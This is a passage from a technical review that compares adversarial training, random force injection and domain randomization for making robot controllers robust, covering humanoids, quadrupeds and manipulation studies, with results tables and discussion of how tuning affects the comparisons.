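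The table records one outcome for each reward, so chance in training may have influenced some of the results. Still, if Shi and colleagues had used only the zero-sum attacker, they would have found no falls and might have concluded that the controller was safe. That attacker's failure is also another reason to be careful with poor RARL results on legged robots, since the adversary in training may have taught the controller to handle bad walking conditions without ever coming close to making the robot fall.

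### Occasional attacks on a humanoid

In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compare random and chosen disturbances more directly. They trained controllers for the Unitree G1 on two tasks, walking over difficult terrain and imitating recorded human motions. Their attacker corrupts the controller's sensor readings and commands and changes how the motors respond, but does not push the robot. For example, it can shift a joint-angle reading by up to 0.015 radians (about 0.9 degrees) and raise or lower a joint's torque by up to 5 percent. On the terrain task, it can also distort the height map of the ground around the robot.

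Randomization varied the same quantities within the same limits as the adversary, so the main difference is whether the values were drawn at random or set by a trained network. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task, combined across the two tasks, with the reported spread.

| Disturbances in the test | Trained without disturbance | Trained with DR | Trained with occasional attacks |
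|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3 ± 7.3% | 94.4 ± 5.7% | 97.4 ± 2.1% |
| Learned attacker | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 95.7 ± 6.4% |

Under random disturbances, randomization and adversarial training did about equally well, with a three-point gap that was smaller than the spread. Under the learned attacker, the randomized controller and the one with no hardening both scored zero. Because zero is the bottom of the scale, these scores don't rule out that randomization adds some protection. Shi and colleagues found a clear benefit from random pushes when they measured the force needed to cause a fall, and a similar measurement on the humanoid might have shown a difference between the two controllers.

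The attacker's distinctive feature is a switch. At every step it chooses a disturbance and also decides whether to apply it, with b = 1 for yes and b = 0 for no. Writing R̂ for the attack reward, the attacker solves

$$\max\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\hat R(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{t} b_t$$

The attacker loses a penalty λ from its reward for each step on which it attacks. On the terrain task, the attack reward is 1 for a fall, plus smaller amounts for tilting, rolling, pitching and moving vertically, and λ is 0.1. Ignoring those smaller amounts, the reward for a fall offsets the penalty for ten attacked steps, or a fifth of a second at the controller's 50 decisions per second. The attacker therefore has to be selective about when it attacks. In one run it did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then attacked a few times as the robot moved onto a staircase, and the robot fell.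 It attacked more often on harder terrain and during dancing than during simple walking.

Zhang and colleagues also avoid the zero-sum game by giving the attacker a separate reward for destabilizing the robot. The attacker maximizes that expected reward minus the controller's expected return. They argue that an attacker in a zero-sum game may stop improving, which leaves the controller overfitted to a weak opponent. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that the reward targets the wrong outcome. The two explanations are compatible, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a zero-sum attacker for comparison, so the humanoid results do not show how much the change of objective contributed.

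The learned test may also not have been fully independent of training. The controller and the attacker trained in alternating blocks of 100 updates, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they then tested the finished controller against a newly trained attacker or the one from training. If they reused the attacker, the 95.7 percent may partly reflect the controller's familiarity with it, a problem that Vinitsky and colleagues exposed by swapping adversaries between seeds. The zeros for the other two controllers are more reliable evidence, since those controllers had never trained with any attacker.

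### A random-force control with the same limit

To compare learned forces with random ones, Long and colleagues trained four controllers for the Unitree Aliengo quadruped, each for 5,000 rounds of updates on slopes, stairs and uneven ground. Two trained under forces of up to 100 newtons from a learned disturber, and two under forces in random directions whose maximum size rose steadily from 0 to 100 newtons. One controller in each pair also had an extra loss term based on H-infinity control. The shared training setup randomized friction, motor strength and delays, among other things, so even the full method adds an adversary to domain randomization rather than replacing it.

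The disturber's reward is the controller's cost minus a penalty that grows with the size of the force. The cost measures how far the robot falls short of the best possible score on its task, mainly on following speed commands. It leaves out rewards for economical or smooth movement, so the disturber gains nothing by merely making the robot waste torque, which was a problem for the zero-sum attacker of Shi and colleagues. The penalty's weight, η, follows a running average of the ratio of total cost to total force. As the controller improves, each newton adds less cost, so η falls and the disturber is penalized less for using force. This makes training harder without a hand-set schedule. The extra loss term pushes the controller to keep the cost within a bound proportional to the disturbance.

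Long and colleagues tested the controllers in three ways. Under random forces of up to 100 newtons, the full method followed commands about as well as the random-force baseline on slopes and somewhat better on stairs and uneven ground, even though the baseline had trained on those forces. The controller trained with a learned disturber but without the H-infinity term failed immediately on every terrain. Under sudden half-second pushes of 150 newtons every four seconds, the full method recovered better, especially on stairs and uneven ground.

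For the third test, they froze each controller and trained a new disturber against it for 500 rounds. The full method withstood repeated attacks on all three terrains, while the other three controllers failed at the first attack. This answers the concern about familiar opponents, because each controller faced a disturber it had never trained with. But the new disturbers had the same learning process, goal and kind of force as the one used to train the full method, while the random-force controllers had never trained against forces that depended on the robot's state. A more demanding baseline would be a controller trained under the randomly drawn networks of Cha and colleagues, which produce such forces without an adversary.

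The sudden pushes are better evidence on the choice between learned and random forces, because they came in random directions and were stronger than the training limit of both methods. Training with learned forces also did better in a separate experiment on a smaller quadruped, the Unitree A1, which had to walk on its hind legs. One controller trained with random forces and the other with learned forces, both of up to 50 newtons. They were then tested with 0.2-second pushes of 100 to 150 newtons every five seconds. The controller trained with learned forces fell much less often, whether the pushes came along the robot's length or from the side.

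Long and colleagues repeated each evaluation 32 times, but they varied only the test episode, not the training run. A lucky or unlucky training run could therefore account for part of any difference between the four controllers. The immediate failure of the adversary without the H-infinity term may also be less general than it looks, since a single training run can diverge because of its force limit or learning rate.

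The random-force baseline was a serious one. Legged-robot training commonly uses random forces of 0 to 30 newtons, and in a preliminary experiment, training with forces of up to 100 newtons from the start collapsed. Raising the maximum gradually prevented the collapse, but the resulting controller still performed worse than one trained with the disturber. Long and colleagues suggest that the random forces became too easy to withstand late in training because they were not aimed in the most harmful direction.

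### The cost to ordinary walking

A controller can survive attacks by moving so cautiously that it becomes useless, as the RARL controllers with low average returns did on the MuJoCo benchmarks. Shi and colleagues checked for this problem in a second, much stronger controller, which had helped win an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. During fine-tuning, it faced the learned attacker 5 percent of the time and the usual random disturbances the rest of the time. Its average speed-tracking error on four kinds of terrain changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 metres per second. Shi and colleagues warn that a larger share of attacks can make the controller too cautious.

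Zhang and colleagues found that their adversarially trained walking controller outperformed one trained with randomization, both with and without disturbances. Without disturbances, its average speed error was 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.25 for the randomized controller. With random disturbances, the errors were 0.21 and 0.28. On the real robot, its average success rate over five kinds of terrain was 90 percent, compared with 65 percent for the randomized controller. However, the adversarially trained controllers started from a pretrained one and trained further, so their advantage in undisturbed walking may reflect the extra training as well as the attacks.

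How often the attacker acts also matters. When Zhang and colleagues removed the switch and let the attacker disturb every step, the resulting controllers lost more performance as the attack grew stronger. In undisturbed tests, these controllers lost more than the controller trained with randomization. The switch does add a setting to tune, the penalty λ. On the motion-imitation task, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the controller, but raising it to 10 made attacks so rare that the benefit shrank.

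### Whether the attacks resemble real disturbances

An unconstrained attacker tends to jump between its maximum outputs in opposite directions, which Shi and colleagues consider unrealistic. They therefore penalize the size of the attacker's network weights, which limits how sharply its output can change when its input changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues use the same penalty.

Shi and colleagues set tighter limits on the attacker for the competition-winning controller. The attacker could alter the speed command by up to 0.5 metres per second, push each foot with up to 15 newtons along each axis, and shift the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees. It could change each disturbance by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second time step, so reaching full strength from zero took at least 0.2 seconds. The orientation limit is plausible because the robot's estimate was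 sometimes off by almost 3 degrees while it walked on a flat indoor floor.

No single type of disturbance toppled this controller within those limits, but any two together did. A test with only pushes would therefore have missed the weakness, as would a test with a zero-sum attacker. Using only false commands and orientation errors, the attacker succeeded with errors of up to 3 degrees but failed with errors of up to 2 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot. After the controller was fine-tuned, newly trained attackers failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees.

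These limits keep each disturbance realistic at any given moment, but the whole sequence may still be unlikely. A real sensor's errors, for example, are not timed to the moments when the robot's joint positions make it most vulnerable. Shi and colleagues offer some evidence on how hard such sequences are to find by hand. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the first ANYmal controller in simulation. Each had five minutes with a joystick, could push with up to 100 newtons along each axis, and could alter the sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average to bring the robot down. A learned attacker took 1.4 seconds, even though it had no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second.

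The random test is probably closer to ordinary use for a robot that will meet wind, loose gravel and occasional bumps, and in Zhang and colleagues' random test, domain randomization did almost as well as adversarial training. The attack test matters more when a fall could injure someone, or when the robot will walk for so many hours that rare combinations of conditions become likely. It can also find weaknesses in controllers that don't use reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues trained an attacker against an A1 controller that plans its movements from an explicit physical model, and that robot also fell.

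## Comparisons on manipulation tasks

A walking robot faces uncertainty about its own body and the ground, but a robot that handles things must also control an object whose mass, friction and shape it may not know, and only through contact. It fails by dropping the object, missing the target or running out of time, so experimenters usually report success rates instead of returns. Muratore and colleagues call friction and contact models decisive for manipulation, and physics engines differ in how they compute both.

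A disturbance adversary also has more ways to interfere in manipulation tasks. It can disturb the robot's joints, push the object, or control a second robot that takes the object away. However, many manipulation tasks give a reward only on success, so an overly strong adversary is especially harmful to training.

No manipulation study appears to tune both a learned force adversary and domain randomization on the same task. Lee and Lee (2026) tested both methods, along with random forces, but on pendulums. The closest manipulation studies each cover part of the comparison.

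### Learned opponents in grasping

A year before RARL, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016), in *Supervision via Competition*, trained an opponent on a physical two-armed robot, Baxter. One network takes a camera image and picks a place and an angle at which to grip an object. If the grip holds, a second network picks an action to break it. The action is either one of 15 ways of shaking the arm or one of 36 ways of snatching the object with the other arm. A failed grasp gets a training target of 0, and a successful one gets

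$$y = 1-\alpha\,\max_{u} P(u)$$

where P(u) is the second network's estimate of the chance that action u dislodges the object, and α sets how much that estimate counts. A grip that lifts the object but would not survive a shake therefore counts as a partial failure.

The test used ten unfamiliar objects, with ten attempts at each. At a fifth of the gripper's full force, ordinary training succeeded in 47 percent of attempts, training against the shaking adversary in 58 percent, and further training against the snatching adversary in 65 percent. At full force, with rubber on the fingers and a denser search of the image, the rates were 68, 80 and 82 percent. Ordinary training used more grasps, 56,000 compared with about 51,000, so extra data does not explain the gains from adversarial training.

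In testing, the robot only had to lift the object 30 centimetres, with nothing shaking or snatching it, so training against the opponent improved ordinary grasping. The baseline was trained without disturbances, so the comparison does not show whether random shakes would have improved the training targets as much. The first batch of shakes was random, and after the first round the network succeeded in only 43 percent of attempts, but it had by then trained on about a third of the shaking data used for the final network. The study also did not use domain randomization, because the grasps came from the real robot.

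In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), people acted as the adversary, and the robot learned significantly more robust grasps than it did on its own. *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (2025) computes a grasp for a robot hand as a two-player game. The two-player version beat the single-player version at every disturbance level as the force on the object rose fifteenfold. This result bears only indirectly on RARL because the method does not train a controller that reacts over time.

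### An adversary on the joints and in a second arm

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, applied alternating zero-sum training to two tasks, with SAC as the learner. The first task uses D'Claw, a robot claw that has to turn a three-armed object by 180 degrees within 40 steps. The adversary disturbs the joints, so the command that reaches the motors is

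$$a = \hat a + \alpha\,\bar a$$

where â is the controller's command, ā is the adversary's, and each component of both lies between −1 and 1. The team trained with α = 0.6, which they chose after many experiments because it gave the most robust controller. The baseline was plain SAC, trained without disturbance for the same 20,000 episodes.

The team then moved the simulated controllers to the real claw without further training. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts at each strength α, under random noise drawn evenly from the adversary's range and under the learned adversary.

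| Disturbance | Training | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Against adversary | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Random noise | Plain SAC | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Learned adversary | Against adversary | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Learned adversary | Plain SAC | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

At α = 0.5, plain SAC succeeded 88 percent of the time under random noise but only 2 percent of the time under the learned adversary. Testing with noise alone would have missed nearly all of that weakness, much as random pushes missed the weakness of the ANYmal quadruped.

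The attack in the test came from the adversary that had trained alongside the controller, so the 86 percent may partly reflect familiarity with that adversary. The random-noise rows don't have this problem, and the 54-point gap at α = 1.0 is too large to be chance. But a controller trained under random noise of the same strength might have done just as well on those rows. Jian and colleagues used random noise only for testing, and they had no controller trained with randomized masses or friction.

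In the second task, DoubleArmPick, a simulated arm has to pick up a block and place it at a goal within 50 steps, while the adversary controls another arm across the table. The controller earns a reward only for success. To keep it learning despite frequent failures, Jian and colleagues used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the block's final position had been the goal. The adversary learned to push the block off the table or to stretch its arm between the block and the other robot. Against this adversary, the adversarially trained controller succeeded about 50 percent of the time, and plain SAC about 30 percent.

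When the second arm moved at random instead, the adversarially trained controller succeeded in about 64 percent of attempts, slightly less than plain SAC. Still, randomizing mass and friction seems unlikely to prepare a robot for a second arm that steals objects, so theft is the manipulation setting where a learned opponent has the clearest potential advantage. Plain SAC had trained with the second arm locked in place, so the natural control would be a controller trained beside a randomly moving arm.

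### Random forces against randomization on a real arm

Valassakis, Ding and Johns compared the two random methods directly in *Crossing The Gap*, whose random force injection later work applied to quadrupeds. They trained controllers in simulation for a seven-jointed Sawyer arm, all with the same network design and almost all with TD3, and tested them on the real arm without further training. The arm had to reach a point above a table, push a block to a goal, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a goal without falling off.

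Parameter randomization randomized 31 to 67 quantities, depending on the task, including link masses, joint friction, motor settings and time delays. To set the ranges, the team started from educated guesses, compared simulated and real movements by eye, and allowed up to two adjustments after seeing how the trained controllers performed. This took several days. Random force injection had only 7 to 13 ranges to set, which took a few hours and needed no adjustment after training.

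The table gives results on the real arm for controllers without memory, which act on the current observation alone.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell in sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Parameter randomization | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces and observation noise | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

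Each success rate for reaching and pushing comes from 21 attempts, seven at each of three goals. In reaching, random forces therefore succeeded 18 times and randomization 13 times, a gap that could be due to chance. In pushing, random forces succeeded 17 times and randomization 7 times, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. Sliding had only seven attempts, and one success against four falls is no evidence that random forces are better there.

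Differences in training explain part of the pushing result. The randomized controller succeeded only 55 percent of the time in its own randomized simulator, so it had not mastered the task before it was tested on the real arm. The controller trained with random forces succeeded every time in its simulator, which was easier. Randomization may therefore have done worse because varying 67 quantities made the task too hard to learn, and more training or narrower ranges could have helped.

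The advantage of random forces also disappeared for controllers with memory, which can use past observations to estimate the physics. With these controllers, randomization succeeded in 14 percent of reaching attempts and 33 percent of pushing attempts, while random forces succeeded in 10 and 38 percent. Valassakis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their results might allow, that random forces did no worse than randomization and were much easier to set up. They did not train an adversary or deliberately disturb the real arm.

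Randomization can make training harder and still improve transfer. In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues trained a KUKA arm to move its tip to a target and hold it there. They varied delay, motor response and sensor noise, with five training runs per strategy. In simulation, controllers trained under full randomization from the start finished about 14 percent short of an exact solver, while the other strategies finished about 4 percent short. On the real arm, the fully randomized strategy did best. The task involved no object, and the study included no random pushes or adversary.

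### OpenAI's untrained adversary

The AI company OpenAI trained a human-like robot hand to turn a block in its palm, and later to solve a Rubik's Cube. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the real hand reached a median of 13 goals in a row after training with all randomizations. The median fell to two when training left out either the randomized physics or the added effects that the simulator does not model, and to zero when training had no randomization.

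*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) replaced hand-set ranges with automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulator setting. From time to time, the program fixes one parameter at the edge of its range and measures the average number of goals the controller reaches. It widens the range if the average is at least 20 and narrows it if the average is 10 or less.

To cover physical effects that the simulator lacks, the team added a disturbance adversary and cited RARL as its model, but left the network untrained. As in Cha and colleagues' later work on a humanoid, the program draws new random weights for every episode. The network takes in the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and its output disturbs the hand in two ways. It blends into the controller's command,

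$$a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adv}}$$

and it applies forces and torques, scaled by a factor β, to every small piece of the cube. Automatic randomization adjusts α and β, so nobody has to set the adversary's strength by hand.

OpenAI's team compared randomly sampled disturbances, adversaries trained in a zero-sum game (with and without memory), and random networks. The random networks gave the best transfer to other simulated conditions. The team attributes this to diversity, since random networks offer more variety than a trained adversary, even though the trained adversary is a stronger opponent.

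This is the only manipulation result here that ranks a learned adversary against random disturbances, and the paper doesn't report numbers for it or how much the trained adversaries were tuned. The transfer test also probably favoured variety in training. At least in the block experiments, it counted successes in a simulator with hand-set randomization, which resembles the average-return tests where RARL did badly on walking robots.

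In the OpenAI tasks, a controller that drops the cube loses 20 points and the chance to earn 5 points for each further goal, so a zero-sum adversary has a strong incentive to cause a drop. The zero-sum attacker of Shi and colleagues had no incentive to make a quadruped fall, so it is probably not a parallel case. A more likely cause is too little variety in a single opponent, as in the 2020 experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues. The OpenAI paper does not mention trying a group of trained adversaries, which would have tested that explanation.

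The published comparisons on the real hand concern the randomization schedule. The table gives the mean number of goals reached over ten attempts, out of a maximum of 50. Sensors inside the Rubik's Cube measured the angles of its faces.

| Training | Turning a block | Rubik's Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set randomization, about 14 days | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Automatic randomization, about 14 days | 13.3 | 3.8 |
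| Automatic randomization, longest training | 32.0 | 26.8 |

With the same training time, automatic randomization did better than hand-set randomization, clearly on the block and less certainly on the cube. None of these comparisons removes only the random network. The hand-set version used the 2018 randomizations, whereas the list for automatic randomization includes the network, which may explain some of the gap.

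Scores on the real hand are also hard to compare over time. The 2018 block controller averaged 18.8 goals when OpenAI first tested it but only 4.0 in 2019, presumably because the hardware and simulation had changed. The team also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The controller still managed several moves under each condition, but the team did not measure how often it failed.

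### Random forces in recent work on robot hands

Later projects kept random disturbances, mostly as part of domain randomization. *DeXtreme* (2022) reused the random network in a simulator that runs thousands of hands in parallel on a graphics processor. To save memory, all the simulations share one network. Each simulation switches off a different random set of the network's units, and these sets change periodically.

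More recent examples sample forces directly. *Mana* (2026), on tool use with robot hands, calls varied force-related randomization essential to physical robustness. Its random forces on the tool have a standard deviation of 5 to 20 percent of the tool's weight, and each lasts several steps. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) lists external disturbances with mass, friction and motor settings in one randomization table. The average gap between disturbances ranges from 30 to 3,000 steps.

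*In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) uses a random walk, in which each force is the previous one plus a small random change:

$$F_t = \text{clip}\big(F_{t-1}+\Delta F_t,\;F_{\min},\,F_{\max}\big)$$

A random-walk force can build up in one direction over time, as it does when a hand tilts and gravity pulls the tool sideways. Controllers trained this way resisted external disturbances better. Persistent disturbances also helped Campanaro and colleagues' quadrupeds, and a random walk produces them without training a second network. A learned adversary for a robot hand would therefore have to beat a baseline that already includes lasting random forces.

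### What the partial comparisons support

The table lists which training methods each of the main studies ran.

| Study | Learned adversary | Random disturbances | Parameter randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | First batch only | No |
| Jian and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Crossing The Gap* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Josifovski and colleagues | No | Sensor noise only | Yes |
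| *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* | Tried, no figures | Tried, no figures for the comparison | Yes |

These results don't support a ranking of the methods. Training with an adversary beat training without any hardening on a claw, and training with random forces matched or beat domain randomization on an arm, but the tasks, learners and tests differ too much to combine the two findings. Only OpenAI ran all three kinds of training on one task, and training against a learned adversary did worse there than training against random networks. That result favours trying random disturbances before a learned adversary on a robot hand whose training already includes wide randomization. It is weak evidence about tasks like DoubleArmPick, where the disturbance comes from another agent with its own goal.

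The D'Claw task would be practical for completing the comparison, because the simulator, the real robot and the noise tests already exist. The comparison would need one controller trained under random joint noise, another trained with randomized friction and motor strength, and a new adversary trained against each finished controller. Jian and colleagues searched for the best α for their adversary, so the two new controllers would need a similar search over their noise and randomization ranges.

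## How much the result depends on tuning

Jian and colleagues tried many adversary strengths on the D'Claw task before settling on 0.6. Domain randomization needs the same kind of search over its ranges, and either method can look good or bad depending on how well it was tuned. On one simulated robot, a different friction range moved randomization from last place to first. A comparison therefore means little unless the reader knows how much effort went into tuning the method that lost.

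### What the designer has to choose

For randomization, Muratore and colleagues list three choices: which parameters to vary, when to redraw them, and how. Some parameters have no effect on the task. For example, the mass of an idealized rolling ball doesn't change how it rolls, while the length of a pendulum matters a great deal to a controller that has to balance it. Too little variation is pointless, and too much makes learning fail. To find the right amount, Muratore and colleagues suggest starting with a statistical analysis of the robot's sensor signals. They add that these details are crucial but rarely discussed in the literature.

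The designer of an adversary must also choose the largest force it may apply, the body parts it may push, its reward, and the schedule on which the two networks learn. Some of these choices have affected results. A zero-sum reward left the attacker of Shi and colleagues unable to topple a quadruped, and Tanabe and colleagues attributed much of RARL's poor performance to its alternating updates. The number of adversaries is another setting, and three worked best on Hopper.

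### The friction range on HalfCheetah

In the 2020 comparison, randomization came last on HalfCheetah even when it was tested on its own training ranges. Vinitsky and colleagues had multiplied the default friction by factors between 0.1 and 0.9. When they broke the score down by mass and friction, they found that the randomized controller did much better at low friction but had a far lower average. They suspected that the cause was the objective, an average that lets a controller do worse in some settings to do better in others.

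To test this, they retrained with friction factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Randomization now produced the most robust controller, ahead of those trained with adversaries. They call the first range "bad" and the second "good", and conclude that a naive choice of range can produce a brittle controller.

The averaging explanation is incomplete, though. It can explain why a controller does worse on sticky floors in order to do better on slippery ones, but not why the randomized controller's average on the first range was about a third lower than that of the controller with no hardening. Randomization could in principle have found the unhardened controller, which did far better on the average that randomization maximizes, so training must have stopped well short of the optimum. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that optimization difficulties are partly to blame. The failure was therefore mostly in learning,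 and a longer run or a gradually widening range might have fixed it without changing the final range.

Vinitsky and colleagues do not specify whether the test floors in the second experiment changed along with the training range. If they did, the experiment shows that randomization works on a range without the slipperiest floors, which does not help a designer whose robot has to cross ice. Either way, the experiment covers one robot and one alternative range, which the team chose after the first one failed.

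Vinitsky and colleagues add that their adversarial controllers do not have this problem. That is true of the friction range, which their training does not use, but adversaries may still need tuning. The adversary had the same limit on all three robots, and a different limit might have changed its results as much as the friction range changed those of randomization.

### Choosing settings when the score misleads

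Designers normally try several settings and keep the one with the highest return, but this method is unreliable when the simulator includes an adversary. As Vinitsky and colleagues point out, a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak. A low return may mean that the adversary is strong or that the controller is poor.

They used separate training, validation and test sets, as in supervised learning. They scored the candidate training settings on a validation suite with changed masses and frictions and no adversary, and picked the settings with the best mean score. They then trained ten seeds with those settings and ran the eight held-out tests only at the end. The procedure is sound, and the held-out tests guard against settings that happen to suit the validation suite.

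The designer picks the ranges of mass and friction used in the validation suite. Those ranges therefore determine which adversarial training runs count as good, even though an adversary is supposed to make choosing them unnecessary. The held-out tests, which mix the two ends of the friction range, also depend on the designer's ranges.

The training return is also a poor guide for tuning domain randomization, because narrowing the range makes the task easier and usually raises the return. A designer who chose the range by that return would end up with no randomization.

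Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, use a rule that needs no validation suite. Their controller trains only in the nominal simulator, and no second network disturbs it. Instead, the critic subtracts a penalty when it estimates the return:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\int P(s'|s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\,ds' \;-\; \alpha\int \big\|\nabla_w P(s'|s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\big\|_2\,ds'$$

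The first two terms are the usual estimate, the reward now plus the discounted value V of the next state s′. The penalty measures how much that value would change if the physics parameters w moved away from their nominal values w̄. The coefficient α sets how large a change the controller has to withstand, so it acts like a force limit. In the team's preferred version, the uncertainty set also stretches in the directions that affect the value most, which makes it somewhat adversarial.

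The tuning rule is to raise α until the return in the nominal simulator starts to drop. For this version, the resulting values run from 0.00001 for balancing a pole to 0.0005 for a walking robot, a fifty-fold range over six tasks, so a value that suits one task is evidently a poor guide to the next. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures only how robustness affects return in the nominal simulator, and two robots that tolerate the same α could still need very different amounts of protection.

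### How wide the ranges should be

Cha and colleagues tested three sets of ranges for the randomized baseline in their humanoid experiments. The table shows some of the ranges and the error in forward speed. Friction and link mass are multiples of their defaults.

| Ranges | Friction and link mass | Motor constant | Delay | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
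| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The wide ranges raised the error by about a third over the reference ranges, and the narrow ones by more than two thirds. Sideways walking and turning hardly changed. It is odd that the narrow ranges did worst, because the reference figure matches the error that Cha and colleagues report for undisturbed walking, where narrow ranges should be enough. The likely reason is that they trained in one physics engine and tested in another, and the narrow ranges may have been too narrow to cover the difference between the engines.

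Cha and colleagues tried three sets of randomization ranges, which is more tuning than most randomized baselines get. They justify choosing the reference set by its speed tracking, but it then did worse than their own method on springy joints, soft ground and a gym mat. They note that wider ranges generally improve robustness to unfamiliar conditions but can hurt ordinary walking. The wide version might therefore have fallen less often on the mat, but the reference version was the only randomized one they tested in those conditions.

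*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* provides the most systematic evidence on randomization width. It compares PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, the last of which plans with a learned model of the physics. The team scaled mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and link length together, at five levels of coverage. For mass, the factors were 1 (no randomization), 0.85 to 1.15 (narrow), 0.8 to 1.2 (moderate), 0.7 to 1.3 (broad) and 0.5 to 1.8 (extensive). They tested every controller in 15 fixed simulators near the defaults and in 15 shifted ones, where mass, for example, was either 0.7 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.3 times its default.

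The broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat the narrow range on the shifted test, even though they contain all of the shifted conditions and the narrow range contains none. The narrow range still did well on the finger-spinning task in this test.

The published ranges help explain this. Under the broad ranges, a random draw falls in the shifted region 50 percent of the time for mass, 47 percent for damping, 50 percent for motor strength, 40 percent for friction and 67 percent for length. All five fall there together in about 3 percent of episodes under the broad ranges and about 0.2 percent, or one in 520, under the extensive ranges. The training ranges therefore include the test conditions, but the controller rarely trains on them. Many of the other episodes are harder than the test, so they are still useful, but they also make the task harder to learn.

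The team weakened the evidence by using the best training run for each combination in the transfer tests, so the results reflect what a method can do when training goes well. If wide ranges cause more failed runs, these results don't show it, though that drawback is the one most likely to matter to someone who can do only one or two runs.

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker describe the same tradeoff on a real quadruped, but give no figures. When they drew the joint controllers' gains from a large range, the robot failed to learn even in simulation, and with a small range, the learned controller failed on the hardware.

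Randomization is not always necessary. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues trained controllers for Laikago, a quadruped, without varying the dynamics, and the controllers worked directly on the real robot in several gaits. Earlier work with the same robot model had suggested that this would fail. Randomization was also not sufficient, because controllers with no velocity feedback or with stiff joint gains still failed when it was added.

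These results are a reason for caution about comparisons on legged robots. If the joint gains and sensor inputs are well chosen, a controller trained with neither randomization nor an adversary may pass the test, and then the two methods will tie. If they are badly chosen, both methods may fail. Neither outcome would be evidence about which method is better.

### How strong the adversary should be

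*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on five tasks with a safety limit, using a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a quadruped. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the controller may break a safety rule, such as a limit on joint speed, on at most 100 of them. After training, the team varied the length of the pole, the length of the walker's torso or the density of the quadruped over a wide range, depending on the task.

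Queeney and colleagues trained against an adversary that replaces the controller's command with its own at random steps, instead of applying forces. The adversary learns to raise the safety cost rather than lower the reward. They tested it at two strengths, replacing 10 percent or 5 percent of the commands.

Their own method, optimal transport perturbations, also has an adversary, but one that never touches the robot. The program first records ordinary training data. A network then alters each recorded next state ŝ′ before the critic learns from it:

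$$s'_{\text{altered}} = s + (\hat s' - s)\,(1+\delta)$$

A δ of 0.02 increases an angle's change in one step from 0.100 to 0.102 radians. One network chooses δ to lower the predicted reward and another chooses it to raise the predicted cost, and the average size of δ is 2 percent. The method is named after optimal transport, which measures the distance between two probability distributions by the cost of moving one onto the other. This distance defines the uncertainty set.

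The table gives averages over all tasks and test settings, with reward and cost relative to ordinary safe training.

| Training | Within safety limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversary, 10% of commands | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary, 5% of commands | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| DR over the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| DR over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
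| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

Controllers trained with domain randomization earned the most reward but broke the safety limit more often than those trained with either adversary. Queeney and colleagues attribute this to randomization's focus on average performance. Halving the adversary's interventions lowered safety by six points and raised reward by ten, so adjusting the adversary's strength trades safety against reward much as choosing between the two methods does.

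The width of the randomization ranges might also affect the result, but the study tried only one width, the middle half of the test range. The walker, for example, trained with torso lengths of 0.20 to 0.40 and was tested on lengths of 0.10 to 0.50. Training over the full range might have brought randomization closer to the adversary on safety while lowering reward somewhat. The study used five seeds per method, and its significance tests compare each method only with optimal transport perturbations, so the gap between 76 and 82 percent is less certain than the gap between 76 and 88 percent.

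The fifth row is harder to attribute to tuning. The team randomized the pole's mass or the floor's friction, then varied length or density in the test. Randomization helped little, with 55 percent of tests inside the limit against 51 percent for no hardening. The adversary had not trained on the tested parameter either, but it reached 82 or 88 percent. On these tasks, a wrong guess about what would vary hurt results far more than a twofold error in the adversary's strength.

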